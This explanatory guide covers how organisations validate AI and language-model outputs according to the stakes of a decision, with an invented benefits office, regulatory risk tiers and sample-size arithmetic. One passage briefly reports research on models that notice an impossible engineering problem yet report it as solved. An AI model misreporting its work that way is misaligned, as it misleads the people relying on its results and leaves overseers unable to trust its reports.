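# Validating AI outputs according to the stakes of the decision

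## What it means to validate an AI output

Organisations use AI systems to draft text, sort documents, score applications and recommend what to do with a case, and some of the outputs are wrong. Validating a system's outputs means gathering evidence that they are good enough for a stated use. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework now under revision, quotes the quality-management standard ISO 9000, which defines validation as confirmation, through objective evidence, that "the requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled". Because validation is tied to a specific use, nobody can validate an AI system in general. Evidence that a system writes decent appointment letters has almost no bearing on whether anyone should follow its advice to stop a person's income.

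A hypothetical benefits office uses an assistant built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. Each week the assistant drafts 8,000 letters to claimants, recommends 1,500 small corrections to payments, and makes 200 recommendations to refuse or stop a benefit. A caseworker can fix a clumsy letter before it goes out, and the office can reverse a mistaken correction later. A wrong refusal may leave someone unable to pay the rent. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed nineteen people who build products on language models. One interviewee stated the principle this office needs, which is that the evaluation strategy "has to be proportional to what is at stake".

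### The model, the output and the decision

The phrase "AI accuracy" can refer to the accuracy of a model, an output or a decision. The model is the trained software, which the invented office rents from a supplier. An output is what the system produces from one input, such as a letter or a recommendation. A decision is what a person or an automatic rule then does about the output, such as posting the letter or stopping the payment. Outputs and decisions are easy to confuse. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) adopts the OECD's definition of an AI system, which lists decisions among the outputs, alongside predictions, content and recommendations. The two do coincide when software stops a payment with nobody in between, but in most offices they are separate.

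A model's good score is weak evidence that its outputs are correct, because the outputs also depend on the written instructions (the prompt), the search that fetches the relevant files, and the rules that format the result. Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, argue from their work at a financial consultancy that a fault in any of these parts can produce a wrong output even when the model is strong. Their position paper reports no measurements of its own, but Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) provide some in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*. They had language models screen the titles and abstracts of 1,131 studies for a literature review. The models found fewer of the eligible studies when given all the records at once than when given the same records in separate files. The researchers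 therefore treat the whole workflow as the thing being tested.

Outputs and decisions differ even more, because a correct output can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose the invented office's assistant correctly notes that a claimant has not returned her yearly form, and recommends stopping her benefit if a caseworker has phoned her and got no answer. The caseworker, with forty files to clear, skips the call and stops the payment. The claimant was in hospital. The decision was bad, but neither a test of the model nor a review of this output would have found a problem.

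Medicine has a less obvious version, in which the bad decision makes the model look good. A model might predict poor survival for a certain group of patients. If doctors trust it and withhold a treatment that would have helped, the patients die early and the prediction comes true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) formally characterises a set of such models, which harm a group of patients when used but still separate high-risk from low-risk patients well afterwards. It also shows that if a model is well calibrated both before and after its introduction, meaning its predicted risks match observed frequencies, it is useless for decisions because using it did not change patients' outcomes. An organisation that monitors only predictive accuracy can miss this kind of harm.

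### Reference answers and error rates

Scoring an output requires a reference answer, which is the answer that counts as correct. NIST quotes a standard that defines accuracy as closeness to "the true values or the values accepted as being true", and most office work relies on accepted values. No instrument measures whether a refusal was right, so an expert reviewer (a person qualified in the field, often called a subject-matter expert or SME) reads the file and judges.

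The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong, by a definition of "wrong" that the organisation has written down. If reviewers find that 30 of the invented office's 1,500 payment corrections are mistaken, the error rate for corrections is 2%. A single rate for the whole assistant would be much less useful. At 2%, the office's 9,700 weekly outputs would include 194 errors. If these were spread evenly, four of the week's 200 refusals would be wrong. In principle, all 194 errors could be wrong refusals, and the manager would still read "98% accurate". This is why Payzun and colleagues ask for results by category and for the worst failures.

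Reference answers also have gaps. In the screening study by Figalová and colleagues, a record got a verified verdict only if somebody read the full paper, which happened for 859 of the 1,131 records. Nobody knows whether the other 272 were eligible, so the researchers call their estimates of recall (the share of eligible studies that a workflow kept) "operational" and do not claim that they cover the whole set. Any organisation that learns the right answer only for reopened cases has the same gap.

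### Why ordinary software testing is not enough

A payroll program returns the same result each time for the same input, its specification defines the right result, and the program changes only when its owner installs a new version. A tester can therefore run a case once, compare the result with the specification, and rely on that check until the next release. All of these assumptions can be false for systems that run on language models.

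Identical inputs can give different outputs. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) turned 500 US appeals cases on which the judges had split into short questions about which party should win, and asked each of three models every question twenty times. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero. Claude-3.5 still changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini-1.5 on 50.4%. The models are proprietary, so the researchers could only guess at the cause. One possible cause is that different servers add up long lists of numbers in a different order.

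Those models are old now, and the questions were deliberately hard, but newer models still behave this way. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) scored 572 CVs seven times, with nothing changed between runs, and compared each run's top-five shortlists with those based on the average scores. On average, 18.3% of the places differed for GPT-6.1 Sol and 29.6% for GPT-6 Luna, partly because the models' coarse scores left candidates tied at the cut-off. Labels of "fit" or "not fit" were far steadier, with only 1.7% and 5.6% differing from a CV's usual label. How much instability matters therefore depends on how the output is used, because small changes in a score can alter a shortlist but usually don't move a CV across a yes-or-no threshold.

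An aggregate score can hide inconsistency between runs. Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice under nominally identical conditions, and both runs recovered a little over 82% of the verified eligible studies. But the runs disagreed on 94 of the 1,131 records, and 29 eligible studies were kept in only one run. If the invented office's 200 weekly recommendations varied at that rate, which there is no particular reason to expect, a second run would change about 17 of them. The office would probably find it hard to defend a refusal that a rerun might have reversed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls steady success or failure on repeated attempts at the same task "outcome consistency", and notes that inconsistent approvals or denials erode users' trust.

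Consistency does not prove correctness, though. JEV is a "decision model" that returns probabilities for fixed options and writes no text. Its answers barely changed in the CV study, where 2.9% of shortlist places differed. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) also tested JEV on contracts, asking for each of thirty labels twelve times. JEV got 21 of the thirty right every time, and Gemini-3.5-Flash also got 21 right every time. Because a system can consistently repeat a wrong label, the paper calls for comparing repeated answers with reference answers as well as with each other.

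Some tasks have several acceptable answers. Two caseworkers would write different letters about the same late payment, and both could be fine, so the office learns almost nothing from comparing a letter word by word with a sample. Payzun and colleagues describe the same difficulty in finance, where an answer may be correct but incomplete, or fluent but poorly supported by the documents. The reviewer therefore has to judge these answers against criteria. Sometimes even the conclusion is open. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert read pairs of opposite conclusions from the same model, and the expert found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model's analyses gave the arguments different weight from one run to the next. For such a question, a single reference answer records which side won in court, and scoring against it measures agreement with the court more than sound reasoning.

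Finally, the supplier can change the model. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) describes a test with thirty flawed engineering problems that should have been rejected. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them in three runs, but only 12 in a fresh run. The results of two other models hardly changed. It is unclear from the data whether the model behind the service had changed or its ordinary variation is wider than the first three runs showed. A customer who saw such a drop could not tell either. Even an announced upgrade can cause problems. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring Agents in Production* that newer models can break working agents, which are systems that carry out several steps with the help of tools. Some teams therefore keep the old model running beside the new one. Payzun and colleagues recommend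 rerunning accepted cases, known failures and high-risk scenarios whenever a model is replaced, because a model with better benchmark scores may still refuse, cite or express confidence differently.

### Spot checks, protocols and monitoring

Validation tends to start informally and develop in stages. A spot check means looking at a few outputs without a fixed sample size, a pass mark (the error rate that a system must meet) or a record. Twelve of the nineteen practitioners in the study by van der Maden and colleagues began with spot checks, which they called "vibe checks". Spot checks are good for discovering what to test. One interviewee used early, loose prompting to find out what to look for in the responses, then generated a larger and more orderly batch for users to rate. Another turned his own dislikes into a list of explicit criteria. In the invented office, a caseworker who reads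 twenty draft letters might notice that the assistant keeps quoting last year's payment rates, an error that nobody had thought to put on a checklist. She cannot learn from twenty letters how often the error happens, because a small sample is compatible with a wide range of error rates.

A validation protocol is a document, fixed before testing, that states what reviewers check, how they check it, who they are, what pass mark applies and what follows a failure. It is fixed beforehand because people who have seen the results can choose a definition of "error" under which the system passes. The test produces an error rate, with a statistical margin, for a named use. NIST adds that the test cases should be representative of the conditions of expected use. One way to get such cases is a shadow deployment, in which the system runs beside the existing process and staff record its outputs without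 acting on them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests this for high-risk uses. Banks are familiar with this kind of validation, since their supervisors had guidance on model risk before chatbots built on large language models existed. But the results describe the system only as it was during the test. Models, prompts and document collections change, so the 2026 paper treats validation as a continuous process rather than a single check at the start.

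Continuous monitoring means measuring a system repeatedly while it is in use, often enough to notice a change in accuracy. It needs a feedback loop, which is a way to report errors found in use to the people who can correct the system or its checks. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have a model score each output and send the low-confidence ones to experts. They also select a random sample of the high-confidence outputs for review, which gives them a chance to catch mistakes that the scoring missed. Collecting feedback can still fail to produce corrections. Van der Maden and colleagues found teams that had plenty of evaluation data but could not act on it because they could not tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the document search or the model.

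Each stage depends on the ones before it. Someone has to read enough outputs to know which errors the protocol should define. Monitoring then uses those definitions and compares later figures with the protocol's result to detect changes. If monitoring shows a rise in complaints of an unfamiliar kind, the sensible next step is another spot check of some cases. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal checks are a necessary adaptation to unpredictable systems and deserve support, not replacement. That seems right for discovering errors, but informal checks would not justify the invented office continuing to refuse benefits.

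Many organisations had not got much further when researchers last asked. Eleven of the nineteen practitioners had tried to make their ad hoc checks reusable, but most of those eleven had not made them as formal as they wanted. Pan and colleagues found that 15 of their 20 case-study teams worked without a curated set of test cases and expected outputs. In their survey, 74% relied on people to check outputs, though only 31 respondents answered that question. Both studies gathered their data in 2025, largely through professional networks, so the proportions are rough. Guidance on the monitoring stage is also thin. NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published in March 2026, still lists two relevant questions as open: how often to monitor, and whether the frequency should depend on the level of risk.

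## Sorting decisions into classes by their stakes

If experts in the invented benefits office read all 9,700 of the assistant's weekly outputs, more than four-fifths of their reading would be letters. The office would do better to sort its decisions into classes, each with similar stakes and the same checks. A common way to judge the stakes combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the AI output counts in the decision compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the result is if the decision is wrong.

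### Model influence and decision consequence

Both ratings come from engineering. ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, covers computer models of medical devices, such as a calculation of the stress on an implant. Under the standard, the riskier it is to rely on a model, the more evidence a manufacturer needs for it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later adapted the idea to AI in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A footnote credits ASME V&V 40 and adds that the standard's developers had physics-based models in mind.

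The guidance has seven steps: the company defines the question, defines the model's role in answering it (the "context of use"), assesses the model risk, plans how to show that the outputs are credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and any deviations, and decides whether the model is adequate for that use. The third step sorts decisions by model risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the decision's consequence. The FDA wants companies to rate the two independently, and to rate the consequence as if they did not know how the model would be used. Otherwise a company could count the AI's small part in a decision twice, once to lower the influence rating and again to lower the consequence rating.

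The FDA works through two hypothetical cases. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to predict who is at low risk and can go home. Influence is high because the model alone determines where a participant spends those hours. Consequence is high because someone sent home by mistake could have the reaction far from treatment. The model risk is therefore high.

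Drug B comes in vials, and an AI system inspects images of every vial to check its volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high here as well. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch without relying on the AI. The FDA therefore rates the influence as low and the model risk as medium.

An office should be careful about copying the second case. Measuring a sample will reveal a filling line that has drifted, but it will usually miss a single bad vial. In the same way, if the invented office audits one refusal in twenty, it may learn that the assistant has become unreliable, but the audit does nothing for the other nineteen claimants, whose cases the assistant influenced as much as it would have without the audit.

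The FDA expects stricter acceptance criteria and a fuller description for high-risk models, and may ask for only minimal information about some low-risk ones. These expectations are not yet binding, as the FDA's page for the guidance still labelled it a draft and "not for implementation" in June 2026.

In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) adapt the same standard into a table that rates influence and consequence as low, medium or high. The table combines the two ratings into five levels of risk and matches each level to a form of human oversight. A model that recommends bank loans is high in both influence and consequence, so a loan officer keeps the final decision. A model that predicts which students will struggle has high influence and medium consequence, which makes its risk medium-high, so a teacher or counsellor reviews each prediction before acting. Appointment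 scheduling in a clinic has medium influence and low consequence, so staff only monitor it and step in when something goes wrong. These examples are illustrations, and Kandikatla and Radeljić do not test whether the assigned oversight works.

A wrong output does harm only if it leads to a wrong decision and that decision hurts someone. The expected harm in a week is roughly n × e × t × c, where n is the number of outputs, e is the error rate, t is the share of wrong outputs that become wrong decisions, and c is the average harm from a wrong decision. The two ratings, influence and consequence, are rough judgements of t and c. They don't include the error rate because nobody has measured it yet. They also don't include the number of outputs, and this omission matters a lot for an office that handles many small cases.

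### Objections to risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table that turns two ratings into one level of risk. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox showed that a typical matrix combining the probability and severity of a harm can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, and that it can give the larger of two risks the lower rating.

The table by Kandikatla and Radeljić can give the riskier of two uses the lower rating if one puts numbers on it. Suppose influence and consequence are each rated from 0 to 1, with "medium" starting at one third and "high" at two thirds. A use with 0.35 for both is medium on both, so the table rates it "medium". A use with 0.65 for influence and 0.30 for consequence is medium on the first and low on the second, so the table rates it "low-medium". But multiplying the two numbers gives a risk of 0.12 for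 the first use and 0.20 for the second.

Cox also found that risk matrices can do worse than random choice when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that common harms are mild and rare ones severe. Many offices have this pattern. In the invented office, for example, the assistant produces forty letters for every refusal.

Defenders of matrices mostly propose ways to improve them. *Improving Risk Matrices* (Levine, 2012) recommends logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the risk by a fixed factor. *Recommendations on the Use and Design of Risk Matrices* (Duijm, 2015) accepts many of the criticisms and suggests plotting risks on continuous axes instead of forcing them into boxes. Cox himself advised using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements built into them.

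The objection about ranking matters less when an organisation only wants to choose a set of checks, because swapping two middling uses does little harm. A more serious problem is that one label can cover very different situations. The table by Kandikatla and Radeljić rates as "medium" both a grave decision in which the AI plays a small part and a trivial decision that the AI makes alone. The first probably needs an expert to read individual cases, while the second may need only an automatic count of errors. The boundaries between levels can also be unclear. The same paper gives credit approval as an example of review by a person before action, but later assigns loan approvals the stricter form of oversight, in which a person stays in command.

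An organisation can avoid most of this by recording both ratings next to the class, and by basing the class on the consequence alone when it is very serious. The invented office would then put every decision that can take away someone's income in the top class, however small the assistant's part in it.

### How other authorities draw the classes

US bank supervisors use a different pair of factors. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) in April 2026, replacing the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. It sorts models by materiality, which depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how significant a model's output is to the bank's business decisions, and a bank can measure it by, for instance, the size of the affected portfolio. Purpose is a matter of judgement. A model that helps to meet a regulatory requirement or manage financial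 risk generally counts as riskier than one that does neither. A bank may only need to list an immaterial model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. Material models call for more comprehensive and rigorous oversight.

Exposure includes the volume of business, which the FDA's two ratings leave out. But the Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and considers it from the bank's side. Wrongly refusing a customer may cost the bank very little. A benefits office that copied this definition would probably underestimate the stakes of wrong refusals, because they save the office money unless the claimant appeals.

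SR 26-2 is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it, but they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance has no classes for an assistant like the one in the invented office.

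The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and was one of the three agencies, has since covered part of this gap. Its bulletin of 4 November, *Super Intelligence* (2026), introduced a framework for bank examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. The framework (OCC, 2026) bases classification on the potential consequences, the transfer of agency to the system and the degree of human oversight, not on technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff to draft internal documents.

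The framework has four illustrative tiers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes Tier 4 as covering uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1 covers uses in which the system has significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, no tier has a fixed list of checks. Higher-risk uses may warrant tighter limits on autonomy, more substantive human oversight and more rigorous testing, but examiners and banks have to judge how much.

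The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the April guidance, said the bank agencies also planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, "in the near future". In June, a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, still described the request as a plan. The third agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), later published its own request, which mentions agentic AI but concerns examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. The joint request does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

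The Canadian federal government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets checks for four impact levels, which depend on how strongly a decision affects people and how long the effects last. The levels range from Level I, where effects are brief and reversible, to Level IV, where they are irreversible and perpetual. The system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Outside peer review starts at Level II, and Level IV requires more of it.

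Canadian departments determine a system's level with a questionnaire that produces an impact score as a percentage, and Level III starts at 51%. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for its safeguards gets a 15% deduction from the impact score. A system that scores 58% before the deduction therefore falls from Level III to Level II, and no longer needs a person to make the final decision. This seems to be a weakness, since even good safeguards may not replace that person.

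US federal agencies have only one special class of AI use. Under Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, a use is "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. An agency must then test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer affected people a way to appeal. If a use does not meet these requirements and has no waiver, the agency must stop it.

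The EU's AI Act has a high-risk class too, defined mainly by a list of uses. The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce or revoke those benefits. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) summarises the duties for this class, which include risk management, testing, data governance, human oversight and accuracy. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

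These schemes differ on whether human involvement can lower a decision's class. The EU exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence the outcome, such as those that only prepare material for a human assessment, unless they profile people. The OCC includes the degree of human oversight among its factors. Under the OMB's memorandum, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. The OMB's approach is safer for an organisation that has never measured how often its staff catch a wrong recommendation.

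### Questions that place a decision

An organisation still has to sort its own decisions into classes, and five questions cover most of the criteria in these schemes. The first is how severe the harm would be for the person affected. The answer should include the worst plausible outcome, because an average can make a rare but severe harm look mild.

It then needs to know whether anyone could undo the harm, not just the decision. The hypothetical office can restore a benefit in an afternoon, but that won't get the claimant's flat back if she has already lost it. Canada's levels include reversibility, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists it among the OCC's factors.

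The stakes also depend on how many people the decisions affect each week and how many a single failure could affect. One outdated table of payment rates could make thousands of outputs wrong on the same morning.

The fourth question is who would notice an error, and how soon. The FDA mentions that some risk tools include the ability to detect harm, and Kandikatla and Radeljić include it in their assessment of consequence. A claimant will probably spot a missing payment, but someone who is wrongly refused may believe the decision was correct.

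Finally, the organisation should check whether a person can really overrule the output. According to the OCC's framework, as reported by National Law Review, a reviewer may need expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject or stop an action, and large numbers of approvals can undermine the oversight. A job title and an "approve" button are not enough, so the organisation should check how long reviewers have for each case, whether they see the underlying file, and what happens to them if they disagree often.

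The table gives the invented office's answers.

| | Draft letters | Payment corrections | Refusals and stopped benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs per week | 8,000 | 1,500 | 200 |
| Harm if wrong | Confusion or an extra phone call | Usually a small loss | Loss of income, perhaps of a home |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, with a second letter | Mostly, though an overpayment can become a debt | The decision, but often not its effects |
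| When would someone notice? | Usually before posting | After weeks or months | Perhaps never, without an appeal |
| Can a caseworker overrule it? | Yes, by editing | In theory, with a minute per case | Yes, if there is time to read the file |
| Model influence | Medium | High | High |
| Decision consequence | Low | Medium | High |
| Decision class | Low stakes | Medium stakes | High stakes |

Two of these placements depend on choices by the office. Letters are low stakes only because a fixed template supplies the deadline for an appeal. If the assistant wrote the deadline, a wrong date could make a claimant lose the right to challenge a refusal, and those letters would belong with the refusals. The influence rating for refusals is high even though a caseworker signs each one, because the office has no evidence yet that caseworkers notice bad recommendations. A decision's class then determines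 the pass mark, the sample size, who reviews the outputs and how far an automated grader may replace a person.

### How decisions end up in the wrong class

The simplest mistake is to give a whole system one class. About 82% of the invented assistant's outputs are letters, so a busy manager might register it as a "drafting tool" and apply the checks for letters to everything. A similar mistake proved costly in finance. In the early 2000s, according to the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), the market and regulators for a time treated all AAA-rated debt as equally low in risk. The rating covered both ordinary corporate debt and complicated bundles of securities, and it helped the market for those bundles grow quickly. Putting the whole assistant in the top class would waste experts' time, most of which would go to checking letters. The OCC's framework avoids both errors by suggesting that banks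 assess each use separately.

Organisations may also put a decision in a lower class because a person is nominally in charge. If five caseworkers share the 1,500 payment corrections and each has five hours a week for them, they have one minute per correction. A caseworker can click "approve" in a minute but can hardly check a payment history, so in most cases the assistant is making the decision. Organisations have a strong incentive to overlook this, because a lower class means less testing and a faster launch. They should therefore count human review as a reason for a lower class only after measuring it, for example by planting errors and checking how often reviewers catch them. The section on expert reviewers discusses how well such checks work.

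Small errors can also add up to a large harm without any single case looking serious. Suppose, as before, that 30 of the invented office's weekly corrections are wrong. If each costs a claimant £120 before somebody fixes it, claimants lose £3,600 a week, or about £187,000 a year. Suppose also that four refusals a week are wrong, and caseworkers stop one. If each of the other three costs a claimant £2,000, claimants lose £6,000 a week from refusals, so the corrections do 60% as much financial damage. These sums leave out the effects of an eviction, so refusals still belong in the higher class, but the losses from corrections are a good reason to keep them out of the lowest class.

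The total can be worse when errors share a cause. The Federal Reserve asks banks to consider model risk across all their models as well as for each one, because several models may rely on the same data or assumptions. In the invented office, an outdated table of payment rates would cause errors in letters, corrections and refusals at the same time. Assessing the three separately, as if their errors were unrelated, would underestimate that risk.

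A system's class can also become wrong as people find new uses for the system. Say the invented office adds a feature that summarises claimants' letters, and classes it as low stakes because staff only use the summaries to find things. After some months, caseworkers stop opening the original letters and refuse benefits based on the summaries. The software has not changed, but it now has a large influence on a serious decision, and nobody has tested whether the summaries leave out facts that matter for eligibility.

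The earlier evidence may not support the new use. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a hiring system that accurately predicts how long employees stay in a job. An employer who treats a low prediction as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant is relying on a claim that the prediction does not establish. Mukundan and colleagues argue that an organisation should assess both how well the evidence supports a claim and how severe the consequences of acting on it could be. Influence and consequence do not measure that support, so a new use calls for reviewing both the evidence and the class.

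A written statement of purpose makes this kind of drift easier to catch. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), another law firm's summary, quotes the OCC's suggestion that banks state a system's boundaries "in terms that can be tested". A use the bank has approved for internal research may need further review before it reaches customers or informs decisions, and activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. For the summaries, the invented office could write that no caseworker may refuse a benefit without opening the original letter. It could then check the access logs each month to see whether caseworkers had followed the rule.

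## Setting the pass mark and the sample size

A caseworker in the invented benefits office checks twenty of the week's 1,500 payment corrections, chosen at random, and finds no errors. Even if 5% of all the corrections were wrong, she would have a 36% chance of getting this result, because 0.95 to the power of 20 is about 0.36. With 95% confidence, she can rule out only error rates above about 14%, so about 210 of the week's corrections could still be wrong.

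For each decision class, the office needs a pass mark and a sample large enough to show whether the assistant meets it.

### Sample sizes when reviewers find no errors

Suppose a share p of a system's outputs is wrong and a reviewer checks n of them at random. The chance that she finds no error is (1 − p)^n. The office chooses the highest error rate it could accept, then makes n large enough that a system with that error rate would look perfect only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

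n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the result is rounded up. For a limit of 5% the office needs 59 clean checks, for 1% it needs 299, and for 0.1% it needs 2,995. Since the invented assistant recommends only 200 refusals a week, the last figure would take fifteen weeks to collect.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives the same formula for software that reads invoices and bank statements, and notes that 2,995 is an illustration, not a universal sample size. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, also gives the formula and cautions that the confidence level describes the test, not the probability that a particular system is below the limit. At 95% confidence, the test would pass a system whose error rate is at the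 limit no more than 5% of the time. An office can choose another level. Showing an error rate below 1% takes 230 clean checks at 90% confidence and 459 at 99%.

The "rule of three" is a shortcut for the 95% level. If n checks find no errors, they rule out error rates above roughly 3/n, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For twenty checks, the shortcut gives 15% and the exact figure is 14%. Drug-safety specialists use the rule when a side effect never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it also works for subgroups, such as one age group. If the office checks 299 refusals and all are right, but only thirty concern disabled claimants, the limit on the error rate for disabled claimants is about 10%, compared with about 1% for refusals overall.

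### When reviewers find some errors

When a sample contains errors, the office can calculate an exact binomial interval. It runs from the lowest error rate that could plausibly produce so many errors to the highest that could plausibly produce so few. NIST's *Confidence intervals* gives the example of an inspector who finds four defective items among twenty, an observed rate of 20%. The 90% interval runs from 7.1% to 40%, with a 5% risk at each end, so the inspector can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 40%.

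The textbook formula for a confidence interval adds and subtracts a margin based on the observed error rate. It works badly here because the lower limit can fall below zero, and the margin shrinks to zero when reviewers find no errors, as if the system were known to be perfect. NIST describes the Wilson interval as a better general method, and the exact interval as better for very small samples or very few errors.

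Allowing one error makes the required sample much larger. To show an error rate below 1%, the office needs 299 checks if it allows no errors, 473 if it allows one, and 628 if it allows two.

All these figures assume that the checks are independent, that the sample resembles the real work and that the reviewers are right. Checks are not independent when outputs share an origin. In Lonkar's example, several invoices from the same supplier may all have the same layout and cause the same error. If the office checks three corrections for each of 100 claimants, and a claimant's corrections tend to be all right or all wrong, the 300 checks are worth closer to 100 independent ones. A larger sample reduces chance variation, but as *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) explains, it does not fix an unrepresentative sample or a biased judge. If reviewers recognise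 only 60% of errors, 299 clean checks leave room for a true error rate of 1.7%, and the office needs 498 clean checks to get back to 1%.

### Good systems that fail and bad systems that pass

A sample can lead the office to accept a bad system or reject a good one, and the zero-error formula controls only the first risk. Suppose the limit is a 5% error rate and the office checks 59 outputs, allowing no errors. A system with a 5% error rate will pass only 5% of the time, as intended. But a system with a 1% error rate, a fifth of the limit, will fail 45% of the time.

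Manufacturers deal with this through acceptance sampling, which the US military used for bullets in the Second World War because testing every bullet would have used them all up. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, the main purpose is to decide whether a batch is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality. A simple plan sets the sample size and the maximum number of errors the sample may contain. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* calls the chance of rejecting a good batch the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk, and gives a typical range of 1% to 20% for each.

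Each plan in this table gives a system with a 5% error rate at most a 5% chance of passing. The plans differ in how likely a system with a lower error rate is to pass.

| Outputs checked | Errors allowed | A system with a 1% error rate fails | A system with a 2% error rate fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 45% of the time | 70% |
| 93 | 1 | 24% | 56% |
| 181 | 4 | 4% | 30% |
| 311 | 9 | under 1% | 10% |

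The larger sample makes the office less likely to reject a good system, without making the test any easier for a bad one. A small office with little reviewing time can still protect its claimants with 59 checks, if it accepts that it will often reject a system it could have used.

The office must not extend the sample after seeing the result. Suppose reviewers check 59 outputs, find one error, and decide to check another 34 under the second plan in the table. A system with a 5% error rate now has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.5%. If the office keeps adding checks whenever it dislikes the result, the risk of passing such a system keeps growing. In the "double sampling" plans NIST describes, the first sample can lead to acceptance, rejection or no decision, and a second sample settles the undecided cases. The office has to fix the rules for both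 samples beforehand so that the combined risk stays within its limit.

### How the stakes set the pass mark

The office still needs a way to decide whether its limit should be 5% or 0.1%. Harold Dodge, who helped popularise acceptance sampling, wrote in 1942 that the amount of inspection should vary with the importance of what is inspected. The office can work out by how much with a simple calculation of costs.

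Reviewing an output before anyone acts on it pays when

cost of the review < error rate × catch rate × loss per error

The right-hand side is the average loss that a review prevents. Suppose 2% of outputs contain a mistake, a review costs $6, and reviewers catch 60% of mistakes (an assumed rate; the next section covers measured ones). Reviewers then stop a mistake in 1.2% of the outputs they read, so a review breaks even when a mistake costs $500. If a mistake costs $50, the average review prevents only $0.60 in losses, compared with $60 if a mistake costs $5,000.

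The same formula also gives a pass mark. Reviewing every output costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below cost ÷ (catch rate × loss), which is 20% for the $50 mistake and 0.2% for the $5,000 mistake. An office that wants to let outputs through without individual review should first show that its error rate is below that figure. This would take 14 checks with no errors for the $50 mistake and 1,497 for the $5,000 mistake.

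Lonkar's version of the rule also counts errors that remain after review. Reviewers sometimes make a correct output wrong, which reduces the benefit of review. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses minutes instead of money. In his main example, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an existing error and ten to repair it, while a missed error wastes ten hours. Below an error rate of about 0.85%, checking takes more time than it saves. Showing that a system's error rate is that low takes 352 checks that find no errors.

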